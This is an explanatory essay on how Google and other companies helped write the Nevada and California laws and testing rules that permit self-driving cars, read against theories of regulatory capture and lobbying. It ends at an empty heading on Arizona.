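# How technology companies write the laws that permit their own autonomous products

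## What it means for a company to write the law its product needs

Some technology companies build products that existing law forbids or does not foresee, and then help write the law that permits them. This has gone on longest with self-driving cars. Google campaigned for a statute in Nevada in 2011, and carmakers and operators of robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) later brought their own bills to other states. Companies that train large AI models now help draft AI laws. Most of the cases come from the United States because US states wrote most of these laws. Supporters see the practice as co-design, in which officials and companies draft rules together, but officials keep the final say and other interests get a hearing. To critics, it is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers a law or a regulator toward its own interests and away from the public's.

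For cars, a state's vehicle code governs who may drive, what may use the road and how. Legislatures wrote these codes assuming that every vehicle has a person at the controls who can hold a license, pay attention and answer for a mistake. An automated driving system replaces that person with hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving. A company that wants to put such a system on a public road can rely on the absence of a law against it, persuade the legislature to pass a statute that expressly authorizes it, or obtain a permit.

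### Silence, authorization and permits

The case for leaving the law silent rests on the old principle that the law permits whatever it does not prohibit. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith applied this principle to driverless cars in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (2013), reporting that a review of international, national and state law had found no categorical ban on automated driving. The full study, published under the same title (Smith 2014), concluded that a computer could probably steer, brake and accelerate lawfully without real-time human input.

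"Probably" is an important qualification there. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which binds the United States and which no state can repeal, requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Smith thought that a car performing as safely and lawfully as a human driver would satisfy the treaty, but no court had said so. New York required a driver to keep one hand on the wheel, and the District of Columbia required the driver's full time and attention. Smith told a reporter, in an article Stanford CIS reposted as *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, that where a code is silent or unclear, the answer depends on interpretation or on how officials choose to enforce it. State officials will read such a code as allowing or forbidding the technology according to whether they favor it. A company doesn't have to do anything to obtain a code's silence,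 but a new governor or a bad crash can end it.

A statute that expressly authorizes a product removes doubt about whether it may be used. The company gains a right that it can show to investors, insurers and the police. No official has to approve each case, so the state loses its chance to refuse unless the statute restores it.

A permit system requires a company to get an agency's approval before it operates. A testing permit lets the company try its vehicles on public roads under stated conditions, which often include a safety driver who watches the system and takes over when needed. A deployment permit lets the company offer the vehicle or service to the public. The agency can refuse a permit, attach conditions, ask for data and suspend the permit later. Many statutes authorize the technology in general but require a permit for particular uses.

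The first state laws on automated vehicles did less to free the technology than the press reported. Smith argued that Nevada, Florida and California mainly regulated the vehicles rather than "legalizing" them. Nevada made companies register both the vehicle and its operator specially, while neighboring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, had no such requirement. In an interview reposted as Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*, Smith later said that specific legal frameworks make the rules more onerous. So a company that asks for a statute may be asking for burdens it could have avoided. In return, it gets certainty, official endorsement and, if it supplies the draft, a say in what the burdens are.

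The companies went to the states because the United States divides motor vehicle law between the federal government, which regulates the vehicle, and the states, which regulate the driver and the use of the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for new cars and can order a recall when a defect poses an unreasonable risk. States license drivers, register vehicles, and write the traffic rules and insurance requirements. Driving software falls into both areas, since it is part of the vehicle and does the driver's job. Early test cars were ordinary models with added sensors and computers. They kept the steering wheels and pedals that the writers of federal standards had assumed, so the open questions were mostly about state law. A car built without those controls raises federal questions as well. Federal power may also extend further than the federal government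 has used it. Kohler and Colbert Taylor (2015) discuss it as covering the use of autonomous vehicles as well as their design and sale, and Congress can override state law in a field it chooses to occupy, which is called preemption.

### Changing the law as a business plan

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) call a company a regulatory entrepreneur when it pursues a line of business for which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. A company can fit this definition in one line of business and not in others. In an earlier draft, Barry and Pollman (2016) used Google as an example, because its search engine needed no new law but it entered the self-driving business intending to persuade states to open their roads. They wrote that the self-driving business could not succeed in the long run unless states changed their laws, which is hard to reconcile with Smith's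 finding that the cars were probably already legal. The business still fits their definition, which covers serious legal uncertainty as well as outright prohibition.

Most of their examples come from Uber, the ride-hailing company. It worked in legal gray areas, arguing in effect that the taxi rules were written without an app like its own in mind. In San Francisco it reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand from transit regulators, and in Paris it paid its drivers' fines. It also tried to grow "too big to ban," cutting fares so far that it sometimes lost money on each ride, expecting that officials would hesitate to take away a service many voters used. Uber also organized those users politically. When New York's mayor moved against the company in 2015, it used its app to rally riders and drivers, who sent City Hall more than 20,000 emails in five days.

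The Virginia episode comes closest to company-written law. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating. Uber sent its users the contact details of the official involved, hundreds of them wrote to him, and the company hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave the drivers alone. Uber's lobbyists then submitted a proposed temporary operating permit, and the state granted it a few weeks later.

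Barry and Pollman expect this strategy to work best for a business that can add users quickly and cheaply, reach them often, and appeal to both the affluent and people of modest means. It also depends on the law, since a fine on the company deters less than prison for its executives. States and cities usually change their laws faster than Congress does, the same spending has more effect there, and a company can start with the friendliest places and leave the rest for later. Pressure from angry customers works on politicians but rarely on judges with life tenure. Napster, a music-sharing service, gained users from the publicity around the copyright suit against it, but still lost in federal court and went bankrupt.

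A self-driving car project in 2011 met only some of these conditions. It could choose among fifty states, but it had no customers to mobilize and no service that could grow too big to ban. It had to use older methods that Barry and Pollman also describe, hiring lobbyists and well-connected advisers and working patiently to persuade legislators.

Corporations have mostly lobbied to defend businesses that were already lawful and profitable, as American carmakers did when they fought fuel-efficiency rules for years. A regulatory entrepreneur builds a business that depends on changing the law or having it left unenforced. A credible promise not to enforce a law is as useful to the company as an amendment. Regulatory entrepreneurship also differs from regulatory arbitrage, in which a company accepts the existing rules and changes the form of a transaction to get better treatment under them. Barry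 and Pollman admit that the boundary is a matter of degree.

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, by Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, does not treat the practice as good or bad in itself. A newcomer with money at stake can overturn a law that protects a small, organized group at everyone else's expense, such as the state laws that forced Tesla to sell its cars through independent dealers. But it will push for whatever suits its profits, which may not match the public's interest. In an interview with The Regulatory Review, *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman distinguished between whether a company got the legal change it wanted and whether consumers and others ended up better off in the long run. It is much easier to establish whether the company got its legal change.

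### How companies influence lawmakers

Theorists of influence disagree about what passes between a company and the people who make the rules. The economist George Stigler gave the classic answer in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation." He argued that firms acquire regulation from government much as they acquire other products in a market, and that, as a rule, an industry obtains its regulation and has it designed mainly for its own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although the idea is now associated with him.

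A ProMarket retrospective (2021) explains Stigler's mechanism as a problem of organization. A compact group of producers, each with a lot at stake, can agree to pay for lobbying and campaigns. Consumers are numerous, each has little at stake, and they remain uninformed and unorganized. Politicians who face both groups have reason to side with the producers. Carrigan and Coglianese note that firms can gain barriers against new competitors this way, among other benefits. Another anniversary essay in ProMarket says that Stigler overclaimed, and cites his most famous line as the main example. His theory also fits the regulatory entrepreneur awkwardly at first, because that company is usually the new competitor trying to get in. The theory fits better once the company has won entry, because it then has good reason to favor a rule that only it can meet.

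Hall and Deardorff (2006) conclude in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbying is mostly free staff work for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. Vote buying does not explain why lobbyists spend most of their time on these allies, or why the sums involved are so small. One study they cite found that farm groups raised their contributions by only $180 per vote during debate on the 1985 farm bill. Legislators have little time for the many issues they care about, so a lobbyist who knows one issue well can help by providing policy analysis, political intelligence (who will object, how the votes stand) and labor such as drafting and speechwriting.

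Hall and Deardorff's model of lobbying borrows from the economics of consumer choice. A legislator has a fixed amount of effort to divide between progress on one issue, say driverless cars, and progress on everything else. Lobbying increases the effort available without changing the legislator's preferences. How much this helps the lobbyist depends on the form the help takes. Suppose, hypothetically, that a legislator has 100 hours and always gives a tenth of her time to cars. If a lobbyist simply saves her 10 hours, she has 110, and cars get 11. If the lobbyist instead matches each hour she works on cars, her 10 hours become 20. Hall and Deardorff think that real lobbying resembles this second form, a matching grant, because a lobbyist cannot introduce a bill, bargain with colleagues or vote. The legislator has to do that work herself, which may leave her less time for other issues.

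A company's draft bill is this kind of subsidy, and so is a model bill, a draft that a company or group offers to legislators in several states. The theory describes Congress, but many state legislators serve part-time with little staff, so a finished draft should help them more than it helps members of Congress. Company wording in a statute does not show that anyone changed their mind or sold a vote, since the sponsor may have wanted driverless cars all along. But the subsidy does help decide which of a legislator's many goals gets worked on and whose version reaches the floor. Public interest groups can give the same kind of help, and in Hall and Deardorff's account legislators welcome it even from groups with no money or votes to offer. Such a group still needs someone who understands the technology.

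*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) examines that last condition in rulemaking, the process in which a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and issues a final version. The agency must consider everything it receives, and participants may send as much as they like. A company with engineers and lawyers can therefore submit more technical material than anyone else has the resources to read. Groups with less money drop out, and the agency faces one well-prepared party that can also threaten to sue. Wagner calls the result information capture. It requires no bribe or promise of a job, and it can happen even when officials are determined to resist it or the dominant party is not trying to manipulate anyone.

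Wagner's figures come mainly from the Environmental Protection Agency. In a preliminary study of its rules on hazardous air pollutants, industry sent more than 76 percent of the comments and took part in every rulemaking. Public interest representatives, who in this study included state and local regulators, sent about 5 percent of the comments and took part in fewer than half of the rulemakings. Between proposal and final rule, the agency made on average more than ten changes that weakened a rule and two that strengthened it. Wagner says that the studies show an imbalance but do not establish its cause, and that the pattern is consistent with her theory.

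A legislature has no duty to read every submission, so a flood of paper matters less there, and dependence on companies for information matters more. When a product is new, its maker may hold nearly all the facts about how it works and how often it fails, and the term "information capture" can sensibly cover influence gained this way too. Omari Simmons raised the same worry about regulatory entrepreneurs in a 2018 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, observing that apparent capture may partly reflect a gap in expertise between companies and government.

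### What it takes to prove capture

People allege regulatory capture far more often than they demonstrate it. In response, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard. It defines capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The definition covers both writing laws and applying them. Anyone who claims capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat, and show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

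A law does not meet any of these requirements just because it benefits a company. The benefit might be a coincidence, a mistake, or a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who warns of circular reasoning because every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A law that opens the roads to driverless cars necessarily benefits their makers, and it also benefits other people if the cars crash less often than human drivers do.

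Documents that look damning need the same caution. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records an interested observer's prediction and does not show what the commission later did. Similarly, a memo in which a company boasts of having written a bill proves intent and perhaps action, but showing an effect on policy requires separate evidence.

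The standard is particularly hard to apply to company-drafted statutes. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that the intent of a duly enacted statute can stand in for the public interest, so that capture can be identified by an agency's departure from that intent. This works for agencies but fails when a company supplied the statute, because the statute's intent is then partly the company's own. The definition also requires capture to be intended, so it would exclude Wagner's information capture when that happens without intent, however lopsided the outcome. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, and think that false alarms are the more common mistake.

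They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but still leaves the public better off than with no rule. Without a statute on driverless cars, a company could often operate them with no special duties. A statute that the company shaped to its liking might still be better for the public if it required reports to the state or let the state suspend operations.

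### Five questions to ask of any case

Direct proof of capture is rare, so it helps to ask narrower questions that a bill, a hearing record or a permit can answer.

1. Who supplied the text? A company draft is evidence of action, and comparing it with the enacted law shows what legislators changed. On Hall and Deardorff's account it says little about whether the sponsor needed persuading.
2. Who else was heard? Rivals, safety groups, labor unions, cities and the agency that must run the program may all know things that the company left out. An invitation to comment counts for little if nobody else could afford to study the proposal.
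3. Does the law shut out rivals? This is Stigler's concern, and the place to look is the definitions and eligibility rules, where a few words can limit a permission to one kind of company.
4. What can the state learn? Reports of crashes and failures, access to data and expert staff of its own let a government check what the company tells it. Without them it depends on the company for the facts long after the law has passed.
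5. Can the state stop the product? A permit that an agency can suspend leaves this power in public hands, while a bare authorization may force the state to pass a new law. The power also has to survive success, since a service with enough customers can become too big to ban whatever the statute says.

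## Google and the first self-driving car laws, 2011–2012

Google's campaign for a self-driving car law began in January 2011 at a trade show in Las Vegas, where David Goldwater, a lobbyist and former Nevada legislator, started talking with Anthony Levandowski, one of the leaders of Google's self-driving car project. *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (Associated Press, 2014) describes the meeting and what followed. Google's test cars had already covered more than 100,000 miles in California, with a safety driver behind the wheel. When the two men discussed legal obstacles, Goldwater advised Google to start in a smaller state than California, where the politics could be rough. Nevada was next door, and its legislature had a reputation for light regulation. Google hired Goldwater, and Nevada passed a self-driving car law five months later.

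Accounts differ on whether Google needed a law permitting self-driving cars. The Associated Press wrote that driverless cars were "almost certainly illegal" in the United States at the time. The Stanford legal scholar Ryan Calo, in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, thought a car should be free to drive itself wherever no law prohibited it, and that the bill would remove any doubt in Nevada. Bryant Walker Smith's later survey of the law supports Calo. Google had also been running its cars in California for some time without a special statute.

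Another motive in the Associated Press account explains the campaign better. Google's team feared that a bad accident might first draw lawmakers' attention to the cars, and that the reaction could set the technology back by years. A favorable law, passed before anything went wrong, would reduce that risk and give Google a precedent to use in its home state, California.

### Two bills in Carson City

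Goldwater spoke for Google at a Senate hearing on February 22, 2011, on a bill to ban using handheld phones while driving. According to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2011), he testified that seven test cars had driven 1,000 miles with no human intervention and more than 140,000 miles with occasional human control. He said the only accident happened when another vehicle hit one of the cars from behind at a traffic light. He told the senators that the governor's office and the director of the Department of Motor Vehicles already supported the technology, and that Google was working with the Assembly's transportation committee on a request for a bill. The senators asked when the cars would be available and whether delivery companies would use them, but none asked for the evidence behind the safety figures.

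Google's request became half of Assembly Bill 511. At the bill's hearing on April 7, the chair explained that the committee had combined two requests, one about plug-in electric cars and the other about autonomous vehicles (Nevada Legislature, *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation*, 2011). A lobbyist for General Motors presented the electric-car half, which dealt with parking, and Goldwater presented the rest. He asked the members to imagine summoning an empty car by phone, riding it to work and releasing it to pick up someone else. He said the bill would promote economic development at no expense to the state.

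Assemblyman Randy Kirner asked whether Nevada would get a commitment in return, or whether the same work would go on in California, Arizona and elsewhere. Goldwater answered that committing to a place was hard in a global economy, but businesses tend to go where the law is ready for them.

The hearing record does not establish who wrote the bill's text. When Assemblyman Jason Frierson asked why the Department of Transportation would set the insurance requirements, Goldwater called it a drafting issue and accepted a change. The Department of Motor Vehicles had also brought an amendment after talking with him. The original bill created a new class of driver's license, which would have cost the department money. The amendment replaced it with an endorsement added to an ordinary license, like the one for riding a motorcycle, and moved the starting date to March 2012. Google asked for the law,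 presented it and resolved the cost problem with the agency that would administer it, but others also worked on the text.

Goldwater also spoke for two taxi companies that afternoon. On their behalf, he opposed a bill to exempt certain nonprofit ride services for the elderly from state certification, saying he would be wary of putting his own parents in unregulated transport. About an hour later, he asked the same committee to allow for driverless cars. This shows how the same lobbyist could use safety regulation to keep one newcomer out of the market and bring another in, though nothing about it was improper.

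Nobody testified against Assembly Bill 511. A week later, on April 14, the committee approved the amended bill without discussion, according to the Nevada Legislature's minutes. The Assembly passed the bill 36 to 6 and the Senate passed it 20 to 1, according to its official history, the Nevada Legislature's *AB511* (2011). Governor Brian Sandoval signed it on June 16, less than twelve weeks after its introduction.

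The Associated Press attributes this success partly to test rides that won over the governor and other policymakers, and partly to speed that left carmakers no time to influence the outcome. But Lake Tahoe News' *Nevada creates rules for self-driving vehicles* (2012) dates the governor's ride to July 2011, after he had signed the bill, although other officials may have ridden earlier. At least one carmaker also knew about the bill, since General Motors had its own provisions in it, which gave the company a reason to want it passed.

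Lack of publicity probably helped too. In April, Calo guessed that a newspaper article about Google's cars had inspired the bill, so even a specialist was unaware of the company's part in it. The New York Times reported the lobbying in May and noted that the two bills had received little attention outside the state capitol. Stanford CIS's *Google Lobbies Nevada To Allow Driverless Cars* excerpts the story.

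### What Assembly Bill 511 said

Nevada Revised Statutes' *Autonomous Vehicles* (2011) lists seven sections in the new chapter, five of them definitions. The official digest in the Nevada Legislature's *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* describes an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning "to drive itself without the active intervention of a human operator." Nevada Revised Statutes' *Artificial intelligence defined* (2011) defines artificial intelligence as the use of computers "to enable a machine to duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings."

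Calo found the definition of an autonomous vehicle unclear and even circular. Automation comes in degrees, and ordinary cars already had some. Read literally, the bill might have required the state to test and certify a Lexus that could park itself, which he assumed nobody intended. The definition of artificial intelligence did little to clarify this, because much ordinary software imitates something people do.

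The other two sections required the Department of Motor Vehicles to adopt regulations authorizing autonomous vehicles on the state's highways and to create the license endorsement for people who operate them. Until the department acted, the law authorized nothing in practice. Physics Today's *Self-driving cars get the go-ahead in Nevada* (2011) pointed out that the cars would not be "street legal" at once, and that the department still had to set the operating requirements and insurance standards. Goldwater had told the Assembly committee that the department would deal with all the safety concerns. The legislature took him at his word and left almost every substantive question to an agency that had never regulated such a vehicle.

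### The texting exemption

Google also asked for an exemption from the bill banning handheld phone use while driving. In February Goldwater supported the ban but gave the senators draft wording for the exemption. One version would have exempted anyone operating a car that the state had licensed under the self-driving statute Google hoped to get. Another would have treated self-driving technology like a hands-free device, which the bill already allowed.

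The legislature granted the request in different words. The final text provided that, for the purposes of the ban, "a person shall be deemed not to be operating a motor vehicle" while artificial-intelligence software drives it, as long as some law authorizes the car to drive autonomously. According to the Nevada Legislature's minutes for May 12, the sponsor, Senator Shirley Breeden, described the provision as a compromise made at Google's request. The person behind the wheel could then send text messages while the software drove, because the ban did not treat that person as operating the car.

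Google's exemption was one of several concessions Breeden made. Amateur radio operators also won an exemption, the definition of a phone left out the two-way radios that truckers and taxi drivers use, and the fines were lowered. Seen this way, Google's exemption was routine legislative bargaining. Oddly, though, the exemption and Assembly Bill 511 meant that in a single session Nevada treated the person in the driver's seat both as an operator who needed a special endorsement and as someone who was not operating the car. Each rule suited its own purpose, but neither settled who would be responsible for the car's mistakes.

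### Writing the rules

The statute's self-driving provisions took effect on March 1, 2012, so the department had only months to write rules that no state had written before. Its head, Bruce Breslow, had been fascinated by driverless cars since he saw an exhibit about them at the 1964 New York World's Fair. Goldwater had promised the legislature that the bill would cost the state nothing, and the department had said it needed no additional funds. Breslow never had to ask for a new appropriation, but according to the Associated Press, researching and writing the rules cost $200,000, which he covered by putting other projects aside and moving money within the department.

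By the same account, his staff panicked at first because they did not know the technology. Google knew it and offered to help. David Estrada, then legal director of Google X, the company's division for experimental projects, did most of this work, traveling from San Francisco to Carson City for the department's meetings. Breslow said Estrada's suggestions made the rules far shorter and less onerous than they would otherwise have been.

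Smith recalled a drafting session at which auto industry representatives made suggestions and Google responded instead of the department. "It wasn't always clear who was leading," he said, and he had the impression that Google and the department both regarded the rules as their own.

The argument for this arrangement is that the state needed Google's knowledge. Chris Urmson, who led the self-driving project by 2014, said that very few people understood the technology deeply and that Google thought it important to give policymakers the information to decide well. Nevada's officials had little time, no other state's rules to copy and no experience of their own. These are good reasons to consult Google, but weaker reasons to let it reply to the carmakers, whose own engineers could have given the department a second opinion. The term "information capture" describes this dependence on one company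 for facts, although here the officials welcomed it.

Breslow's remark about shorter rules is hard to interpret without knowing what Estrada's suggestions removed. They may have cut pointless paperwork, or they may have cut safeguards. The department's draft of October 6, 2011, published as Nevada DMV's *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011), at least shows what remained by that autumn. To test on public roads, a company had to:

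- prove that its vehicles had already driven at least 10,000 miles in autonomous mode;
- post a bond or deposit of $1 million;
- equip each car to store the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision;
- keep two trained people in the front seats, both monitoring the system;
- demonstrate the technology to the department's director, who had to approve each application.

These conditions left the state real power. A testing license lasted one year. The department could refuse, suspend or revoke a license on several grounds, including false statements in the application, and could ban any version of the technology that it had reasonable cause to think unsafe.

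Nevada's testing requirements also suited Google. It had driven 140,000 miles before it asked for the law, so it already met the 10,000-mile threshold, while a new company would have to build up its mileage on private tracks or in a state that did not require any. A $1 million bond is also a greater burden for a startup than for Google. Still, the barrier was not very high. The Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun in self-driving car industry* reported in 2015 that the mileage requirement remained in place and that four more companies had obtained licenses.

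Parts of the draft favored the carmakers. The draft excluded parking assistance, adaptive cruise control and similar features from the definition of autonomous technology unless they could drive the car without a person's active control or continuous monitoring. This answered Calo's objection about the self-parking Lexus and kept the industry's existing products outside the rules. The draft also let a manufacturer certify cars for sale to the public if it had built them with autonomous technology. Google fitted its equipment to other companies' cars, so it would have needed a certificate from a separately licensed facility.

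The draft also went well beyond testing. It gave the technology a driver's rights and duties if a car could drive without a human driver, except those that could not sensibly apply. The legislature had never debated that idea in detail, although Goldwater had talked freely about empty cars.

The weakest part was reporting to the state. A company had to store its crash data, but the testing provisions did not require it to send the data to the department. Nevada did not pass a law requiring testers to report certain crashes until 2017, according to *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017), a summary written for the state's legislators.

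### Google's driving test

Google took the first test under the new rules in Las Vegas on May 1, 2012. Journalist Mark Harris's *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* draws on the driving log and e-mails, which IEEE Spectrum obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The department designed the scoring. For each situation on the road, the examiners recorded whether the car drove itself, needed some help or handed over control. Google chose a route it had already mapped, and the department accepted it. Google also set limits on the kinds of road and weather the car would face.

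Urmson sat in the driver's seat with Levandowski beside him. Breslow and Nancy Wojcik, who was in charge of testing and licensing for the state, sat in the back as examiners. Over about 14 miles, the Toyota Prius stopped for pedestrians, merged onto a freeway and dropped back from a weaving cyclist before passing safely. Breslow thought the car was perhaps too cautious at some traffic lights. Google's engineers had to take control twice. At a partly blocked road, the car kept switching between autonomous and manual modes and then stopped, so Urmson took over. Wojcik also noted that it needed help with some turns.

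The test included no roundabouts, and Google's policy was for the human driver to take over at railroad crossings without signals. Breslow told his colleagues in an e-mail that the department could not fail an applicant for something the applicant admitted its vehicle could not do yet. This makes sense if the license then forbids whatever the company has not demonstrated. Nevada did attach such limits to some later permits, which barred cars from highways or from driving in fog. But Google also assured the state in writing that its cars could cope with rain and operate safely at roundabouts, and the test covered neither, so the state had only the company's word for both.

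A department committee approved the license after another drive in Carson City, and on May 4 the Prius received plate number AU-001. Scientific American's *Google Is My Pilot* described the plate's design, an infinity symbol on a red background.

Google made little use of its Nevada license. The company did most of its testing in California, and when the license expired in May 2013, Google did not renew it for at least eight months. Goldwater later told the Las Vegas Sun that the law had had a "tremendous economic impact" by drawing technology companies' attention to the state. Jude Hurin, who ran the department's testing program, said that regulation was the main attraction for the German manufacturer Daimler, which tested an automated truck there. Smith told the same newspaper that it was unclear whether passing a law had increased testing anywhere, though he thought Nevada's early action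 had been an important signal to companies. He saw the Nevada law as partly a stepping stone for Google to test in California.

### The same method in California

Google met the California state senator Alex Padilla in January 2012, before Nevada had issued any licenses. Padilla had an engineering degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and found the idea intriguing. He agreed to sponsor what became Senate Bill 1298. In March, with Levandowski beside him, he rode in the driver's seat of a Google car to the news conference announcing the bill. According to the Associated Press, the arguments were the same ones Google had used in Nevada, that the cars would make roads safer and create jobs.

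Padilla said that Nevada's law helped him persuade colleagues to act, because nobody in California's government wanted a leading company to move jobs out of the state. Competition between the two states thus helped Google in both. Its lobbyist had told Nevada that a new law could attract the industry, and Nevada's law then became a reason for California to pass one, although Google's engineers had been testing in California all along.

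This time, other interest groups had long enough to organize. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers objected that carmakers could be liable when Google's technology failed on one of their vehicles. The concern was practical because Google was adding its sensors and software to Toyota and Lexus models. But trial lawyers, who have considerable influence in Sacramento, successfully lobbied to keep the carmakers liable.

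Howard Posner, the Assembly Transportation Committee staff member responsible for analyzing the bill and suggesting improvements, was troubled that it would let cars operate with no human present. He argued that lawmakers should wait to authorize this until the technology could handle it. Posner said he was told that Padilla did not want to make the change, "which in my mind meant Google was not willing to do that."

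Padilla granted that Google's high profile had helped the bill but said his office made the decisions: "We're always going to have the final say." Some people in the Capitol thought he listened to Google more than to anyone else. Posner's conclusion about Google was an inference, and Padilla, an engineer who liked the technology, might well have refused the change without prompting. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, he looks like an ally whom Google helped rather than an opponent whom it converted. Because he and the company wanted the same thing, it is harder to tell whose decision it was. But the committee's own analyst did advise waiting, and the bill went ahead without the change.

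Governor Jerry Brown signed California's bill at Google's headquarters in September 2012. As in Nevada, the statute left the motor vehicle department to write the detailed rules for testing and public use.

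## Testing permits in California and open roads in Arizona, 2012–2018

California's first detailed rules for self-driving cars covered only testing and took effect in September 2014. Eleven companies, including Google, obtained permits under them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Self-Driving Cars*. Arizona's legislature had passed no self-driving law, but in 2015 the governor issued an executive order, an instruction to state agencies that needs no vote in the legislature, inviting companies to test there. Uber tested in both states, and in March 2018 one of its cars struck and killed a woman in Arizona.

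### California's testing permit

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a later version of the rules, allowed only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to test its cars on public roads. Autoblog (2014) reported that a company needed $5 million in insurance and that a one-year permit for ten vehicles and twenty drivers cost $150. The fee was small, so the insurance was the main financial hurdle, as the $1 million bond was in Nevada.

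The federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board, later summarized the other conditions in its study of the Arizona crash, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A company testing with a safety driver had to:

- try the technology under controlled conditions before taking it onto public roads;
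- give its safety drivers special training, and have them either control the car or actively monitor it;
- carry no passengers for a fare;
- report crashes;
- report every year how often its cars had disengaged from autonomous mode.

The Department of Motor Vehicles reviewed each application and could ask for more documents before approving it. Justia's *California Code of Regulations* also lists rules for refusing, suspending and revoking permits, and for giving the company a hearing.

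Companies tried to loosen these terms. Harris reports in *Uber Could Be First to Test Completely Driverless Cars in Public* that Volkswagen-Audi and Zoox, a robotaxi startup, unsuccessfully lobbied California to drop the safety driver. Knight Science Journalism (2014), drawing on state records, noted that Google tried to limit the data it would have to report and proposed certifying its cars with computer simulations instead of road tests. California also kept its reporting requirement.

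### Why disengagement counts cannot rank companies

A disengagement happens when the autonomous mode shuts off because the technology has failed or because the driver must take over for safety. Justia's *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* gives roughly this legal definition. Either the car or the driver can trigger a disengagement.

Newspapers and investors can easily use the annual reports to rank companies by dividing each one's miles by its disengagements, but the result depends on where the cars drove. Suppose one company drives 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads with two disengagements, and another drives 10,000 miles downtown with twenty. The second company's rate is ten times worse, but its cars may have met far more cyclists and double-parked trucks. The ranking also depends on each company's own judgment of which takeovers were needed for safety.

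Ranking companies this way could also make testing more dangerous. The NTSB cites criticism by the researchers Koopman and Osyk that a developer can improve its figures by making its system slower to disengage, which lets the car drive closer to the limits of safety. A cautious developer, whose system hands over control at the first sign of trouble, will report more disengagements.

After the 2018 crash, 12 News, a Phoenix television station, compared Uber with Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project. It reported that Waymo's cars averaged 5,600 miles before a driver had to take control to avoid trouble, while Uber's were falling short of a 13-mile target. The gap probably reflects a real difference in ability, but it doesn't show how much safer one company's testing was. Disengagement reports, which record these takeovers, are more useful as a reason to question a single company, especially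 when its figures change suddenly.

### California's 2015 draft and Google's federal contacts

In December 2015 the department published draft rules for the next stage, public use of self-driving cars. They would have required a licensed driver in the car, able to take control at any time, and banned cars without a steering wheel or brake pedal. Google's new prototype had neither. Google said it was "gravely disappointed" and accused California of "writing a ceiling" on what fully self-driving cars could do, according to *Google Is ‘Disappointed’ With California’s New Self-Driving Cars Rules* (Korosec, 2015).

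Other parts of the draft would have affected the whole industry. The draft would have let manufacturers lease cars to the public but not sell them, and limited their first deployment permits to three years. An outside testing organization would have had to check that each vehicle could perform key maneuvers, and the manufacturer would have had to report every month on safety and use. The human operator would have been responsible for traffic violations even while the car drove itself. Pritchard (2015) described the approach as cautious but noted that it could still put Californians behind the wheel of a self-driving car by 2017.

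Google sought help from federal officials well before this draft. Most of the evidence comes from emails and government records collected in Tech Transparency Project's *Google Enlisted Obama Officials to Lobby States on Driverless Cars*. In January 2012, Google's Anthony Levandowski updated Ron Medford, deputy director of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), on the company's lobbying in Hawaii and Florida. A Google lobbyist offered NHTSA's chief counsel contacts at Florida's motor vehicle department, and Levandowski followed up, writing "we have some names for you to talk with FL people." Google and NHTSA met in March to discuss state legislation. Medford later went to work for Google's self-driving division. In 2013, a White House adviser who expected to write policy on self-driving cars asked Google for its "top priorities."

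Oracle, which was fighting Google in court over copyright, acknowledged in 2016 that it was one of the funders of the group that published these records. This funding does not make the emails less authentic, but it is a reason to judge them separately from the group's interpretation. The emails show that Google wanted federal officials to speak to state officials and told them whom to call. They are weaker evidence that the federal officials then argued Google's case.

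NHTSA's 2013 guidance, which the group counts among Google's wins, went partly against the company. As Harris pointed out, it strongly recommended that states require a licensed driver in the driver's seat. It also advised them to allow only testing. California's 2015 draft followed the first recommendation, and Google objected. The company had a clearer success in February 2016, when NHTSA largely agreed that software could count as the "driver" under federal law. But that interpretation concerned federal vehicle standards, and states could still require a licensed person in the car. California had no permit process for cars without drivers until April 2018.

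### Arizona's executive order

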